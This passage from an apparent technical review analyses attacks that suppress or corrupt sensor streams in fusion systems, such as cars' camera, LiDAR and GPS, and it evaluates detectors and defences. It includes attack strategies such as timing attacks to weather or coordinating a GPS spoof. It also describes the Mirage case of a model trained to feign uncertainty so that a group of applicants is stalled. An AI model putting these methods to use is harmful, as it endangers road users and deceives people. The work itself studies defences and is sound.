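Suppression can reduce the camera's contribution from L to 0 by lowering its weight to zero or its confidence to one half. Corruption can reduce it to −L if the camera becomes as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the correct one. Complete suppression therefore changes the decision only if R is negative, while complete corruption changes it whenever R is below L.

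For example, if all the weights are 1 and the camera gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, then L = 2.20. The only other sensor, a radar, contributes −0.85 if it wrongly gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.3, and +0.85 if it correctly gives 0.7. The table shows the sums.

| Radar | No attack | Camera suppressed | Camera corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.35, pedestrian | −0.85, clear road | −3.04, clear road |
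| Correct | 3.04, pedestrian | 0.85, pedestrian | −1.35, clear road |

When the radar is wrong, the attacker can change the decision by lowering the camera's probability for "pedestrian" below 0.7, without suppressing the camera completely. If the model is continuous, any attack that gradually changes the camera's label crosses this threshold before the label changes. The smallest disturbance to the camera that changes the decision is therefore suppression.

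When the radar is correct, an attack succeeds only if it pushes the camera's probability for "pedestrian" below 0.3. The camera's label changes at 0.5, before the probability gets that low, so only corruption can succeed.

Full corruption also takes more than changing the label. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that an image pushed just over the decision boundary may have very high uncertainty, and a fusion rule might then discount it. But a confident error does not always take a large disturbance. In Wang and colleagues' tests of evidential fusion, small disturbances to one stream ruined most of the decisions.

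### Reaching a second stream

If the radar is correct, the attacker could falsify it and suppress the camera at the same time. In the example, this would lower the camera's contribution by 2.20 and the radar's by slightly more than 0.85. The total reduction is the same as when corrupting the camera alone. Splitting the attack makes each disturbance smaller, but the attacker has to reach two sensors.

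*Cross-Modal Phantom* lists what a coordinated attack on a camera and a LiDAR requires: a separate device for each sensor, an estimate of the sensors' position and orientation relative to each other, and delivery of both signals within the same fusion cycle, typically within tens of milliseconds. Suppressing one sensor while falsifying the other might need less precise alignment, because the suppressed sensor does not have to show a matching phantom, but the two effects would still have to overlap in time.

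A single object can sometimes affect both sensors. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a 3D-printed object meant to sit on the road undetected by either one. If the fusion software follows fixed rules, the attack minimizes the sum of the camera's and the LiDAR's detection confidence. Using one object saves equipment, but the attack corrupts both streams directly, since neither sensor detects the obstacle.

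Direct corruption may need only one stream if the fusion system relies heavily on it. A likely example is the vehicle that hit a traffic barrier after malware deleted the barrier from its LiDAR data. The attacker may also be able to choose an easier target. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that attacks are stronger when they concentrate the disturbance on the more vulnerable streams. Suppression offers less choice because the attacker has to weaken the honest stream that outweighs the wrong one, even if that stream is the hardest to disturb.

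Suppression makes more sense for an attacker who already controls a false stream. Someone spoofing a car's GPS, for instance, already supplies a false position and only needs to weaken the influence of the LiDAR that corrects it. However, it is unknown how much effort it would take to raise the LiDAR's stated uncertainty from outside the car.

Framing can also reduce the number of sources an attacker has to falsify. In a power grid, it can reduce the number to about half of the meters in a critical set.

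### Who would save anything?

Suppression is most likely to take less effort than direct corruption when the target weights its streams by softmax confidence and the attacker either already controls a false stream or can wait for another sensor to make a mistake. Direct corruption probably takes less effort if the other sensors are correct and the attacker would have to falsify one of them. It may also take less effort when the weights depend on total evidence or an OOD score, even if another sensor is wrong.

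Nobody has compared the effort the two attacks require on the same fusion system. For each input, researchers could search for the smallest disturbance to one stream that changes the fused decision, once with the stream's own label fixed, as in suppression, and once without that restriction. The unrestricted search can't produce a larger minimum, because it also allows every disturbance that the restricted search allows. Researchers could then measure how often the two minimums are equal, since in those cases no attack on that stream is smaller than suppression.

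The same experiment could count queries and record the fusion weights, to confirm that the decision changed because the system discounted the stream. Repeating it on inputs where all the other streams are correct, and letting the attacker falsify one of them, would measure the extra effort needed to attack a second stream.

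## Is suppression harder to detect than direct corruption?

Suppression is easy to notice because it raises an uncertainty score that the fusion system itself computes, but it is hard to recognise as an attack because dirt on the lens, glare and fog raise the same score. Direct corruption can leave a stream's uncertainty normal, but it often makes the stream contradict the others, which a monitor that compares sensors can detect.

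### Noticing and attributing

*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) measures noticing a deviation separately from identifying its cause. The study simulated 15 instruments on four oil wells. In some 72-hour episodes an instrument broke down, in others heat or dust disturbed several instruments, and in others an attacker altered the readings. A physical model predicted how the readings should fit together, and a classifier used the mismatches to raise an alarm and identify a cause. The table shows the results for the main simulated site.

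| Cause | Detected | Named correctly at the alarm | Named correctly six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 91% | 74% | 79% |
| Weather | 96% | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 100% | 42% | 73% |

The system detected attacks fastest, after a median of 1.7 hours, but was worst at identifying them as attacks because the first evidence resembled a fault. A moving car cannot wait six hours for a more accurate diagnosis.

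These attackers falsified readings, so direct corruption is also hard to attribute. The exact percentages depend on the simulator, in which some faults and attacks are nearly identical by design. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) also notes that faults and attacks often have similar effects and can mask each other. According to *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025), most studies still treat the two separately.

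Aljumaily and colleagues also tested an attacker who falsified the readings of seven instruments together so that they still nearly fitted the physical model. The system detected this attack in only 45% of episodes and almost never named it correctly. An attacker who suppresses a stream cannot hide in the same way, because fusion discounts a stream only if its uncertainty looks abnormal.

### Detectors for altered images

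Some detectors look for traces of an attack in the image itself. Obadinma tested three of them on a ResNet-50 image classifier, comparing ordinary label-changing attacks with underconfidence attacks. Each detector takes a measurement and passes it to a simple classifier trained to separate attacked images from the rest.

- *Local intrinsic dimensionality* describes how an image's neighbours are spread out in the network's internal features. If doubling the distance from the image doubles the number of neighbours, the local dimension is one; if it quadruples the number, the dimension is two. Attacked images tend to have unusual values.
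- The *Mahalanobis* detector measures how far the features lie from the nearest class in the training data.
- The *spectral* detector splits the image into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform and looks for unusual strengths.

The table gives each detector's AUROC in percent for telling attacked images from ordinary ones, where guessing gives 50.

| Images | Detector | Black-box, label-changing | Black-box, underconfidence | White-box, label-changing | White-box, underconfidence |
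|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Local dimensionality | 90.1 | 54.2 | 93.7 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 99.8 | 90.2 | 99.3 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Spectral | 100 | 70.5 | 100 | 74.9 |
| Caltech-101 | Local dimensionality | 70.2 | 62.5 | 84.8 | 53.6 |
| Caltech-101 | Mahalanobis | 88.9 | 81.9 | 91.6 | 60.1 |
| Caltech-101 | Spectral | 98.0 | 59.1 | 93.4 | 67.8 |
| Traffic signs | Local dimensionality | 86.3 | 71.4 | 95.7 | 88.8 |
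| Traffic signs | Mahalanobis | 95.5 | 83.7 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Traffic signs | Spectral | 99.1 | 83.0 | 99.4 | 94.8 |

The underconfidence attack was harder to detect in all 18 comparisons. The gap ranged from 5 points for traffic signs under white-box attack to 39 points for Caltech-101 under black-box attack.

Obadinma's white-box underconfidence attack may have been harder to detect because it changed fewer pixel values, rather than because it left the label unchanged. To avoid changing the label, it applied only about 5% of the pixel changes at each of its ten steps, so at most about 40% of the pixel values changed. The white-box *overconfidence* attack also preserved the label but applied 80% of the changes at each step, and the detectors scored between 88.7 and 99.0 on it, about as high as on the label-changing attack.

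The black-box comparison has a similar weakness. Only the ordinary attack normally starts with a striped pattern. Stripes should be easy to find in a Fourier spectrum, which may explain part of the spectral detector's perfect score.

None of the three detectors used the fall in confidence, which is the simplest sign of suppression. On CIFAR-100, the black-box attack roughly halved ResNet's average confidence, and a monitor that averages confidence over a few seconds of video would almost certainly detect a drop that large. Dang and colleagues warn that a system under this kind of attack looks healthy because its accuracy stays high, but their warning applies to operators who check only accuracy.

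Newer detectors rely on assumptions that strict suppression may not meet. *USAD* (2026) looks for an unusual spread in the features of attacked images and for unusual responses to added noise. The noise test relies on the fact that an ordinary attack pushes the image across a decision boundary. A suppressed image stops short of the boundary, though it may lie close enough to respond unusually to noise. *AD²* (2026) identifies erroneous camera frames in self-driving systems, but a strictly suppressed frame still leads to the correct label.

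The attackers in Obadinma's test did not try to evade the detectors either. Detectors that catch a fixed attack often fail against an attacker who knows how they work (*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, 2026). The test also compared attacked images mainly with clean ones, but a detector on a car would have to tell an attacked image from a dirty or overexposed one too.

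### Rare attacks and common faults

Even a monitor that notices every suppression attack would produce mostly alarms with innocent causes. Suppose that a camera loses its weight through natural degradation in 1 drive in 1,000 and through an attack in 1 drive in 1,000,000, and that both raise the same alarm. In a million drives there are about 1,000 natural alarms and one attack. The probability that a given alarm comes from an attack is

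1 / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.1%

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that false alarm rates had barely improved since, and that most machine-learning detectors still had a rate of around 1 in 100. At that rate per drive, only about 1 in 10,000 alarms in the example would be an attack.

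When so few alarms are attacks, it can be reasonable to treat every alarm as a fault. In Aljumaily and colleagues' illustrative cost table, sending a technician to a real fault costs 1 unit and treating an attack as a fault costs 50. Asking an analyst to review the alarm costs 3 for a fault and 6 for an attack. If 1 alarm in 1,000 is an attack and the rest are faults, sending a technician costs 1.05 on average and a review costs 3.00. A review has the lower average cost only if the probability of an attack exceeds about 4%. For a car, a missed attack could cost far more than 50 times as much as cleaning a lens, which would lower that threshold.

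When attacks are common, escalating every alarm to the security team can cost less than acting on the cause the classifier rates most likely. When Aljumaily and colleagues gave normal operation, faults, weather and attacks equal weight, escalating every alarm cost 4.28 units per episode. Following the classifier cost 8.80, because it mistook so many attacks for something harmless.

### Clues to the cause

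To raise the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 50%, the evidence has to be about 1,000 times as likely under an attack as under natural degradation. Several weaker clues can add up to this. If the clues are independent for a given cause, their ratios multiply:

odds after the clues = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

The weather is one clue to whether an attack caused a drop in the camera's weight. Suppose 90% of attacks but only 30% of natural drops happen in dry weather with no sun in the lens. If a drop happens in those conditions, the odds that an attack caused it triple from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000.

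A simultaneous shift in another stream is probably stronger evidence of an attack, because an attacker who suppresses a camera or LiDAR may falsify another source at the same moment. If the GPS position jumps in half of all attacks but in only 1 in 1,000 cases where a sensor loses weight naturally, a jump multiplies the odds of an attack by 500. Together with dry weather, that makes the odds 1.5 to 1, a 60% probability. Without a jump, the odds fall to about 1.5 in 1,000. An attacker who waits for a natural GPS error leaves a less distinctive trace, because the error may have begun well before the suppression.

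If many cars share their records, the location of sensor faults can help distinguish an attack from a natural cause. Dirt stays with one car and fog affects every car in the area, but a roadside device affects only the cars that pass it. Low sun can produce a similar pattern by blinding many cameras at one bend, though only at certain hours. Location is less useful against an attacker who follows one car, as in the GPS attack FusionRipper.

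Timing is an ambiguous clue. A lens usually gets dirty gradually, while an attack can start and stop within a second, but so can glare when a car leaves a tunnel. An attacker who knows about these clues can also wait for rain or sunset. The odds of an attack then stay close to the base rate, though waiting leaves the attacker fewer opportunities.

Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much such clues helped in their simulation, using the F1 score averaged over the four causes. This score combines missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1. The full system scored 0.818. Removing the comparison with weather data lowered the score by 0.020, and removing the clue that several affected sensors shared one network gateway lowered it by 0.007. Without any model of how the instruments should relate to one another, the score fell to 0.579. The relations between sensors therefore mattered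 much more than the weather data, at least for attacks that falsify readings.

*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) argues that physical measurements alone do not accurately distinguish faults from cyberattacks, and combines them with logs from the computer system. These logs could reveal malware in a camera, but they would probably show nothing if an attacker shone a light into the lens, because the camera's software would be working normally.

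### Monitors of sensor disagreement

Direct corruption also makes sensors disagree, which a monitor can look for. If an attacker adds a false car to the LiDAR data, for example, the camera still shows an empty road. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a monitor for this kind of disagreement in *What Would Trojans Do?*

Tracking software commonly scores each object by the logarithm of the odds that it is real. A detection that fits the object's expected path raises the score. A missed detection changes it by ln(1 − P), where P is the sensor's chance of detecting a real object. With P = 0.9, each miss lowers the score by 2.3 points. If the false car gains 3 points from the LiDAR in every frame and loses 2.3 from the camera, its score still rises by 0.7 per frame. After ten frames it has risen from 0 to 7, which corresponds to a 99.9% probability that the car is real.

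Hallyburton and colleagues also keep a separate score for each sensor. In this example the LiDAR's score is 30 after ten frames and the camera's is −23. The monitor rejects an object if the gap between the two scores exceeds a threshold. A second defence tracks objects separately with each sensor and then combines the tracks. It estimates distances from the camera image.

They tested both defences on 36 recorded drives from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The first two rows of the table give the percentage of drives in which the attack made a safe scene look dangerous. The last row gives the increase in missed objects per frame.

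| Attack on the LiDAR data | Ordinary fusion | With monitor | Separate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a false object | 56% | 25% | 3% |
| Moves an object nearer or farther | 60% | 35% | 0% |
| Deletes an object | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Both defences stopped many false objects, but they made deletion attacks much more effective. Neither can distinguish a false object added to one sensor's data from a real one deleted from the other's, so both defences treat the object as false and remove it in either case. When the attacker deleted a real car from the LiDAR data, ordinary fusion usually kept tracking it with the camera, but the defended systems discarded the honest camera's detection.

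Suppression can make this kind of monitor less likely to raise an alarm. In Dempster's rule, the conflict C measures how strongly two sensors support different answers. The table gives C for each combination in the earlier example of a camera and a radar facing a pedestrian. It also includes a corrupted camera with belief 0.1 in a pedestrian, 0.8 in a clear road and uncertainty 0.1.

| Camera | Radar wrong | Radar correct |
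|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Suppressed | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Corrupted | 0.13 | 0.41 |

A conflict alarm set at 0.3 would detect the corrupted camera when the radar is correct, but it would never detect the suppressed camera. When the radar is wrong, the undisturbed camera would trigger the alarm, but suppressing the camera prevents this, much as a higher stated uncertainty loosens a disagreement gate. Corrupting the camera to match the wrong radar also prevents the alarm. However, suppression raises the camera's uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.7, so monitoring uncertainty would detect it.

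A disagreement alarm is more informative when honest sensors rarely contradict each other. If they did so in only 1 drive in 100,000, with attacks still at 1 in 1,000,000 and always causing a contradiction, about 1 alarm in 11 would be an attack, which is far better than 1 in 1,000. But MATE's false alarms about honest cars suggest that honest sources may disagree much more often. An alarm also does not identify the faulty source, and TrustFlip exploits this weakness.

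### False uncertainty from the model's owner

The model's owner can also create the false uncertainty. Some institutions let a model abstain when its confidence is low and send the case to a person. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that trains its model to be unsure about a group of applicants, then puts them through long reviews without openly rejecting them. The paper calls this attack Mirage.

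In the chosen cases, Mirage trains the model to give the correct class a probability of ε + (1 − ε)/n and each other class (1 − ε)/n, where n is the number of classes. In one test, the researchers made a model that sorted photographs into 20 classes unsure about willow trees. With ε = 0.15, the target probability was 0.19 for the correct class and 0.04 for each of the others. Accuracy stayed at 92% on willows and 84% overall.

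Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor supply labelled reference data, group the model's predictions by confidence, and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. In the willow test, Mirage raised the expected calibration error from 0.066 to 0.182. Willows make up only 1% of the dataset, too few to cause such an increase if the test data had the same share, so the training probably disturbed the model's confidence in other images too. An owner who avoided this side effect would raise the overall error less. The gap between confidence and accuracy within the targeted confidence range, which was 0.58, would be a better sign of the attack.

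The owner could submit false confidence values, so the audit uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The owner proves that the values come from the deployed model while keeping its parameters secret. The proof took less than a second per example for small models of loan and income data. For a large model that estimates age from photographs of faces, it took an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per example.

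The audit works only if the reference data includes enough of the targeted cases. A failed audit also cannot show intent, since an honest model can have poorly calibrated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat one as a reason to investigate further.

A carmaker could use a similar audit to check whether a supplier had built false uncertainty into a camera's network. The audit would not reveal an outsider who disturbs the camera on the road, because the network would still report normal confidence on the auditor's reference images.

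## Which defences keep an honest sensor from being discounted?

Nobody has tested a defence against suppression on a complete fusion system, so none is known to work. The most direct approach is training that keeps a sensor stream's uncertainty steady under small disturbances. Slowing the car when fusion gives a key sensor less weight can limit the harm. Many defences against direct corruption may make suppression easier, because they discount whichever stream looks disturbed.

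### Discounting the disturbed stream

*Odd-one-out fusion*, a defence that Yang and colleagues tested on systems with three streams, adds a network that compares the streams' internal features. For each stream i, this network outputs a probability oᵢ that an attacker has disturbed it. It also outputs a probability o₀ that all the streams are clean. The system has one fusion network e₀ that uses every stream, and one network eᵢ for each stream that uses all the others. The result is

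o₀e₀ + o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃

If the comparison network assigns a 90% probability to the camera being the disturbed stream, 90% of the result comes from a fusion network that never receives the camera's features.

During training, the researchers attacked each stream in turn. They trained the comparison network to identify the attacked stream, and the fusion networks to give the correct answer despite the attack. In the tests, the attacker knew the whole defence. One task was detecting cars from a camera, LiDAR depth and depth computed from a pair of cameras. The other was recognising actions in first-person kitchen videos from the images, the motion between them and the sound. The table gives average precision for cars and accuracy for actions, both in percent. The last column gives the results for a model that never had the attacked stream.

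| Task and attacked stream | Ordinary fusion | Odd-one-out fusion | Without that stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, none | 93.5 | 90.6 | – |
| Cars, camera | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars, LiDAR depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Cars, stereo depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Actions, none | 30.2 | 31.4 | – |
| Actions, images | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Actions, motion | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Actions, sound | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |

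This is a large improvement against direct corruption. It also limits the damage an attacker could do by suppressing one stream. The attacker searched for any small disturbance that increased the error, including those that would leave the stream's own label unchanged. If the search came close to finding the worst case, suppressing the camera alone would lower the car detector's score by at most about 5.5 points, because the other two streams detect cars nearly as well. In the kitchen task, where each stream carries more information that the others lack, the same limit is 14.6 points, almost half the accuracy.

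The limit no longer holds if the attacker also falsifies a second stream, a case that Yang and colleagues leave to future work. The comparison network has learned to ignore a disturbed camera. Judging from the design, an attacker could therefore disturb the camera just enough for the network to ignore it, so that a false LiDAR reading decides the result. Two false streams that agree with each other might also make an honest third stream look unreliable.

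The comparison network sometimes excludes honest streams even without an attack. It recognised 96.2% of clean inputs as clean in the car task but only 66.8% in the kitchen task, and wrongly singled out a stream in the rest. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the kitchen streams sharing less information. The network could therefore also exclude an honest camera that is the only sensor to detect a pedestrian, because that camera shares little information with the other streams.

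### Making attacked inputs uncertain

Another way to limit corruption is to make a network uncertain when an attack succeeds. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) applies this idea to image classifiers that can abstain. It builds on *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from attacked copies of its training data, with or without the originals.

Evidential adversarial training uses a network that outputs evidence eₖ for each class. At every training step, an attacker looks for the small disturbance that most changes the values ln(eₖ + 1), and the training penalizes that change. This could protect an honest stream by limiting how much a disturbance can raise its uncertainty. If no value changes by more than ρ, the total S = Σ(eₖ + 1) shrinks by a factor of at most e^ρ, so the uncertainty n/S, where n is the number of classes, grows by at most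 the same factor. With ρ = 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.20 could rise to at most about 0.24. The training pushes ρ down but does not guarantee any particular value.

Sournac and colleagues want confidence to stay high when a disturbance leaves the label correct, but they want uncertainty to rise when it causes an error, so that the system rejects the input. In a fusion system, rejection would hand the decision to the other streams. That is the right outcome if those streams are correct, but it would help an attacker who already controls one of them.

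The table shows CIFAR-10 results for one of the four image-augmentation schemes tested. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The risk score is the chance that an answer is both wrong and accepted, averaged over all cut-offs. Its lowest possible value is half the square of the error rate, which a network reaches if it is less confident in every wrong answer than in any correct one. All values are percentages.

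| Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Risk score, attacked | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.1 | 51.6 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| IKL-AT, a recent variant | 85.0 | 56.2 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2 | 55.4 | 10.7 | 10.0 |

The evidential method has the lowest risk score. Its advantage over ordinary adversarial training comes mainly from getting more answers right, because both methods come equally close to their own lowest possible scores.

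The attacker had full access to the network but tried to change its labels. Nobody has measured how far an attack designed to raise uncertainty could lower this network's confidence in its correct answers. The attacks still changed the label or exploited an existing error on 44.6% of the images, and an attacker who only wanted fusion to discount the camera would succeed if those images were rejected.

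### Training for steady confidence

Ordinary adversarial training protects confidence to some extent. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, tested 23 image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks that change the predicted label. With full knowledge of each model, the attacker tried first to maximise the entropy of its predictions, then to minimise it. The difference between the two results is the *uncertainty span*. A short span is better for fusion, because the attacker could then change the stream's weight only a little.

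The table shows the models with the shortest and longest spans on each dataset. It leaves out one model whose apparent robustness Ledda and colleagues consider unreliable, because its design may have hidden the gradients the attack needed. The spans are percentages of the highest possible entropy. The last two columns give accuracy minus average confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Span | Gap, no attack | Gap, attacked to raise entropy |
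|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shortest span | 85.7% | 15% | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, longest span | 93.7% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet, shortest span | 78.0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, longest span | 62.6% | 33% | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The most stable CIFAR-10 model is stable partly because its confidence is always low. It is right 85.7% of the time, but its average confidence before any attack is only about 0.47, so a fusion rule that used raw confidence would discount this stream even then. The designer could rescale the confidence, but that would also widen the range over which an attacker can move it.

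Ledda and colleagues explain the low confidence with a two-class model. Suppose that the true probability of a class is z, and that an attacker can shift the network's output by up to β. Adversarial training then settles on the output

z − β(2z − 1)

For z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, this is 0.77, and an attack can lower it to 0.57. The label doesn't change, because 0.57 is still above one half, but most of the confidence is lost. Resistance to label changes therefore prevents a complete tie between two classes, but not a large loss of weight. The formula assumes that training reaches a perfect balance between the network and the attacker, which real training may not do.

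All 23 models had adversarial training, so the study does not measure how much the training shortened their spans. It also used only entropy and did not require the attacker to keep the label the same.

Obadinma designed two defences against attacks on confidence. *Calibration-attack training* is adversarial training on images whose confidence an attack has raised or lowered without changing the predicted label. *Compression scaling* maps the network's confidence values into a narrow, high range without changing the network itself. If the range is 0.8 to 1, a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.98.

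The test used a black-box attack that lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones. For the ResNet-50 classifier, the table gives the average difference between confidence and accuracy after the attack, as well as accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
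| Calibration-attack training | 84.2% | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

Oddly, training on attacks against confidence gave less protection than training on ordinary attacks. One likely reason is that the ordinary training used disturbances of up to 0.1 per pixel, compared with 0.05 for the confidence training. The confidence training also used a gradient attack that was much weaker than the random search used in the test.

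Compression scaling did best in all three columns, but it would be a poor fit for sensor fusion because it protects honest streams by nearly removing the effect of confidence on the fusion weights. Suppose a fusion rule weights two streams in proportion to their confidence, which is 0.47 for the camera and 0.6 for the radar. Compression turns these values into 0.894 and 0.92, which raises the camera's weight from 0.44 to 0.49. The camera would get the same 0.49 if its confidence had dropped because of a cracked lens.

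Obadinma also tested a defence that slightly alters a model's outputs to mislead an attacker who searches by trial and error. It did about as well as compression scaling on ResNet-50, with errors of 0.225, 0.100 and 0.071. An attacker who can compute gradients inside the network would not depend on those outputs. Averaging two networks gave only partial protection. When a gradient attack targeted the attention-based ViT, the average confidence of a ViT and ResNet-50 pair fell from 0.920 to 0.637.

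### Keeping familiar inputs familiar

A system that rejects unfamiliar inputs needs its out-of-distribution (OOD) score to stay low when someone disturbs a familiar one. HALO, the training method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, works on this directly. It teaches the network to classify familiar images correctly and to give all classes nearly equal probabilities on a set of unrelated images. For both sets, it adds the penalty

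β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, δ is a small disturbance and KL measures how different the two lists are. As training goes on, the worst disturbance to a familiar image tends to be one that makes it look unfamiliar, so the network practises against something close to suppression. HALO also includes a term that is meant to limit the loss of accuracy on undisturbed images.

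The table compares HALO with three other training methods. Each value is the AUROC in percent, averaged over the paper's six comparisons that use CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and targeted each detector's own score.

| Attacks used in training | No attack | Familiar attacked | Unfamiliar attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
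| On unfamiliar images (ATOM) | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| On familiar images (TRADES) | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| On both (HALO) | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

ATOM is trained to stop unfamiliar images from passing as familiar, and it does that fairly well, but it offers almost no protection to familiar images that an attacker wants rejected. A designer who tests an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector only against the first kind of attack could easily conclude that it is robust and install a detector that an attacker can cause to reject honest data.

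HALO's protection comes with a lower score when there is no attack, 91.1% compared with 96.6%, so the detector will more often miss a faulty sensor or a strange scene. HALO has separate settings for the two penalties, so a designer could give more weight to protecting familiar inputs, though the best balance for a fusion system is unknown.

### Repairing a stream before discounting it

Wang and colleagues designed their multi-stream method to recover information from an attacked stream before the fusion rule reduces its weight. They train an evidential network on clean and attacked data to estimate how much evidence each part of a stream's features still provides, and express this as a mask m with values between 0 and 1. The mask splits the features x into a trusted part, x·m, and a suspect part, x·(1 − m). A small network converts the suspect part back into features meant to indicate the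 correct class, and the system adds these to the trusted part. It then reduces the weight of streams that it could not repair and combines the rest with Dempster's rule.

Repair could work well against suppression. If an attack removes evidence, the mask should mark many features as suspect, and the repair network could then restore the evidence for the correct class. The method's high accuracy on attacked face images shows that it can handle attacks meant to cause wrong answers, but its ability to restore lost confidence is untested. An attacker who knows the design could try to create disturbances that the repair network cannot undo, and the last step would then discount the stream.

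Training also penalizes differences between the streams' predicted probabilities. This may reduce false disagreements, but it could weaken a stream that is right when the others are wrong.

### Fixed error margins

The defences so far try to make a stream's stated uncertainty harder for an attacker to change. A fusion rule can also ignore that stated uncertainty. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion*, study a rule in which each sensor delivers an interval that should contain the true value. The engineer sets the interval's width in advance from the manufacturer's specifications, so disturbing the signal can shift the interval but cannot widen it.

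The designer chooses f, the largest number of the n sensors that could be wrong at once. The fused interval runs from the smallest to the largest point that lies in at least n − f of the sensors' intervals. Suppose a car is at 0 metres across its lane and has three position sources, one of which may be wrong.

| Source | Interval, fixed widths | Interval, LiDAR margin raised |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | −0.3 to 0.3 | −1.8 to 1.8 |
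| Camera and map | −0.7 to 0.5 | −0.7 to 0.5 |
| GPS (wrong) | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Fused, f = 1 | −0.3 to 0.5 | −0.7 to 1.8 |

Fixing the widths prevents an attacker from raising the LiDAR's margin. With fixed widths, the middle of the fused interval is 0.1 metres from the truth. If an attacker could raise the margin sixfold, the error would be 0.55 metres.

Ivanov and colleagues rely on three guarantees, all of which assume that at most f sensors are wrong. If f is less than a third of the sensors, the fused interval is no wider than some correct sensor's interval. If f is less than half, the fused interval is no wider than some sensor's interval, which may be false. If f is half or more, the fused interval can be arbitrarily wide and may not contain the true value.

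They also prove that corrupting the least precise sensors does not increase the largest possible width, while corrupting the most precise ones generally does. An attacker who sees the other measurements before sending a false one can do more damage. They therefore recommend that the sensors transmit in order from most to least precise.

The drawback of fixed widths is that a LiDAR in thick fog keeps the narrow interval it had in clear air. If its measurement drifts so far that the interval no longer contains the true position, the LiDAR becomes one of the f wrong sensors. In the example, the GPS is also wrong, so the number of wrong sensors would exceed f. Increasing f to 2 would make the fused interval run from −0.7 to 1.9 metres and lose the guarantee. The rule also compares sensors that measure the same quantity, so it does not easily apply to a camera and a radar that output class probabilities.

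### A minimum weight

A simpler measure is to let the protected sensor's weight vary but never fall below a minimum m. No experiments appear to have tested this as a defence against suppression, but its main benefit and drawback can be calculated. If the other source is wrong by B metres and the protected sensor is correct, the error is at most (1 − m)B. If the protected sensor is wrong by D metres and the other source is correct, the error is at least mD.

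In the earlier example with a GPS position off by 1 metre, suppressing the LiDAR caused an error of 0.8 metres. A minimum LiDAR weight of 0.5 would have limited the error to 0.5 metres. If instead the GPS is correct and the LiDAR is off by 3 metres, with a stated standard deviation of 3 metres, inverse-variance weighting gives the LiDAR a weight of 0.01 and the error is 3 centimetres. The minimum weight would raise that error to 1.5 metres, enough to take a car off a local road.

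If faults are 1,000 times as common as attacks and the errors are of similar size, a minimum sensor weight increases the average error. A designer might still want one to limit the worst case, because an attacker can choose the place and moment where an error does the most harm. Discounting only the affected part of an image, much as TrustReflect masks a disputed region, would keep the rest of the image in use without forcing the system to rely on the disturbed part.

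For Dempster's rule, the equivalent defence is a cap on uncertainty. In the earlier pedestrian example, the decision changed only after the camera's uncertainty passed 0.46, so a cap of 0.4 would have prevented the change. But the same cap would also give a blacked-out camera a total belief of 0.6, based on whatever faint evidence its network produced from a dark image.

In vehicle positioning, the minimum would also have to override the outlier test, because a take-over ends with the filter rejecting the LiDAR completely. Between one GPS position and the next, even a guaranteed LiDAR gain of 0.1 would remove 41% of the error. But if the LiDAR matched the wrong part of the map, the same gain would pull the estimate just as steadily towards the wrong position.

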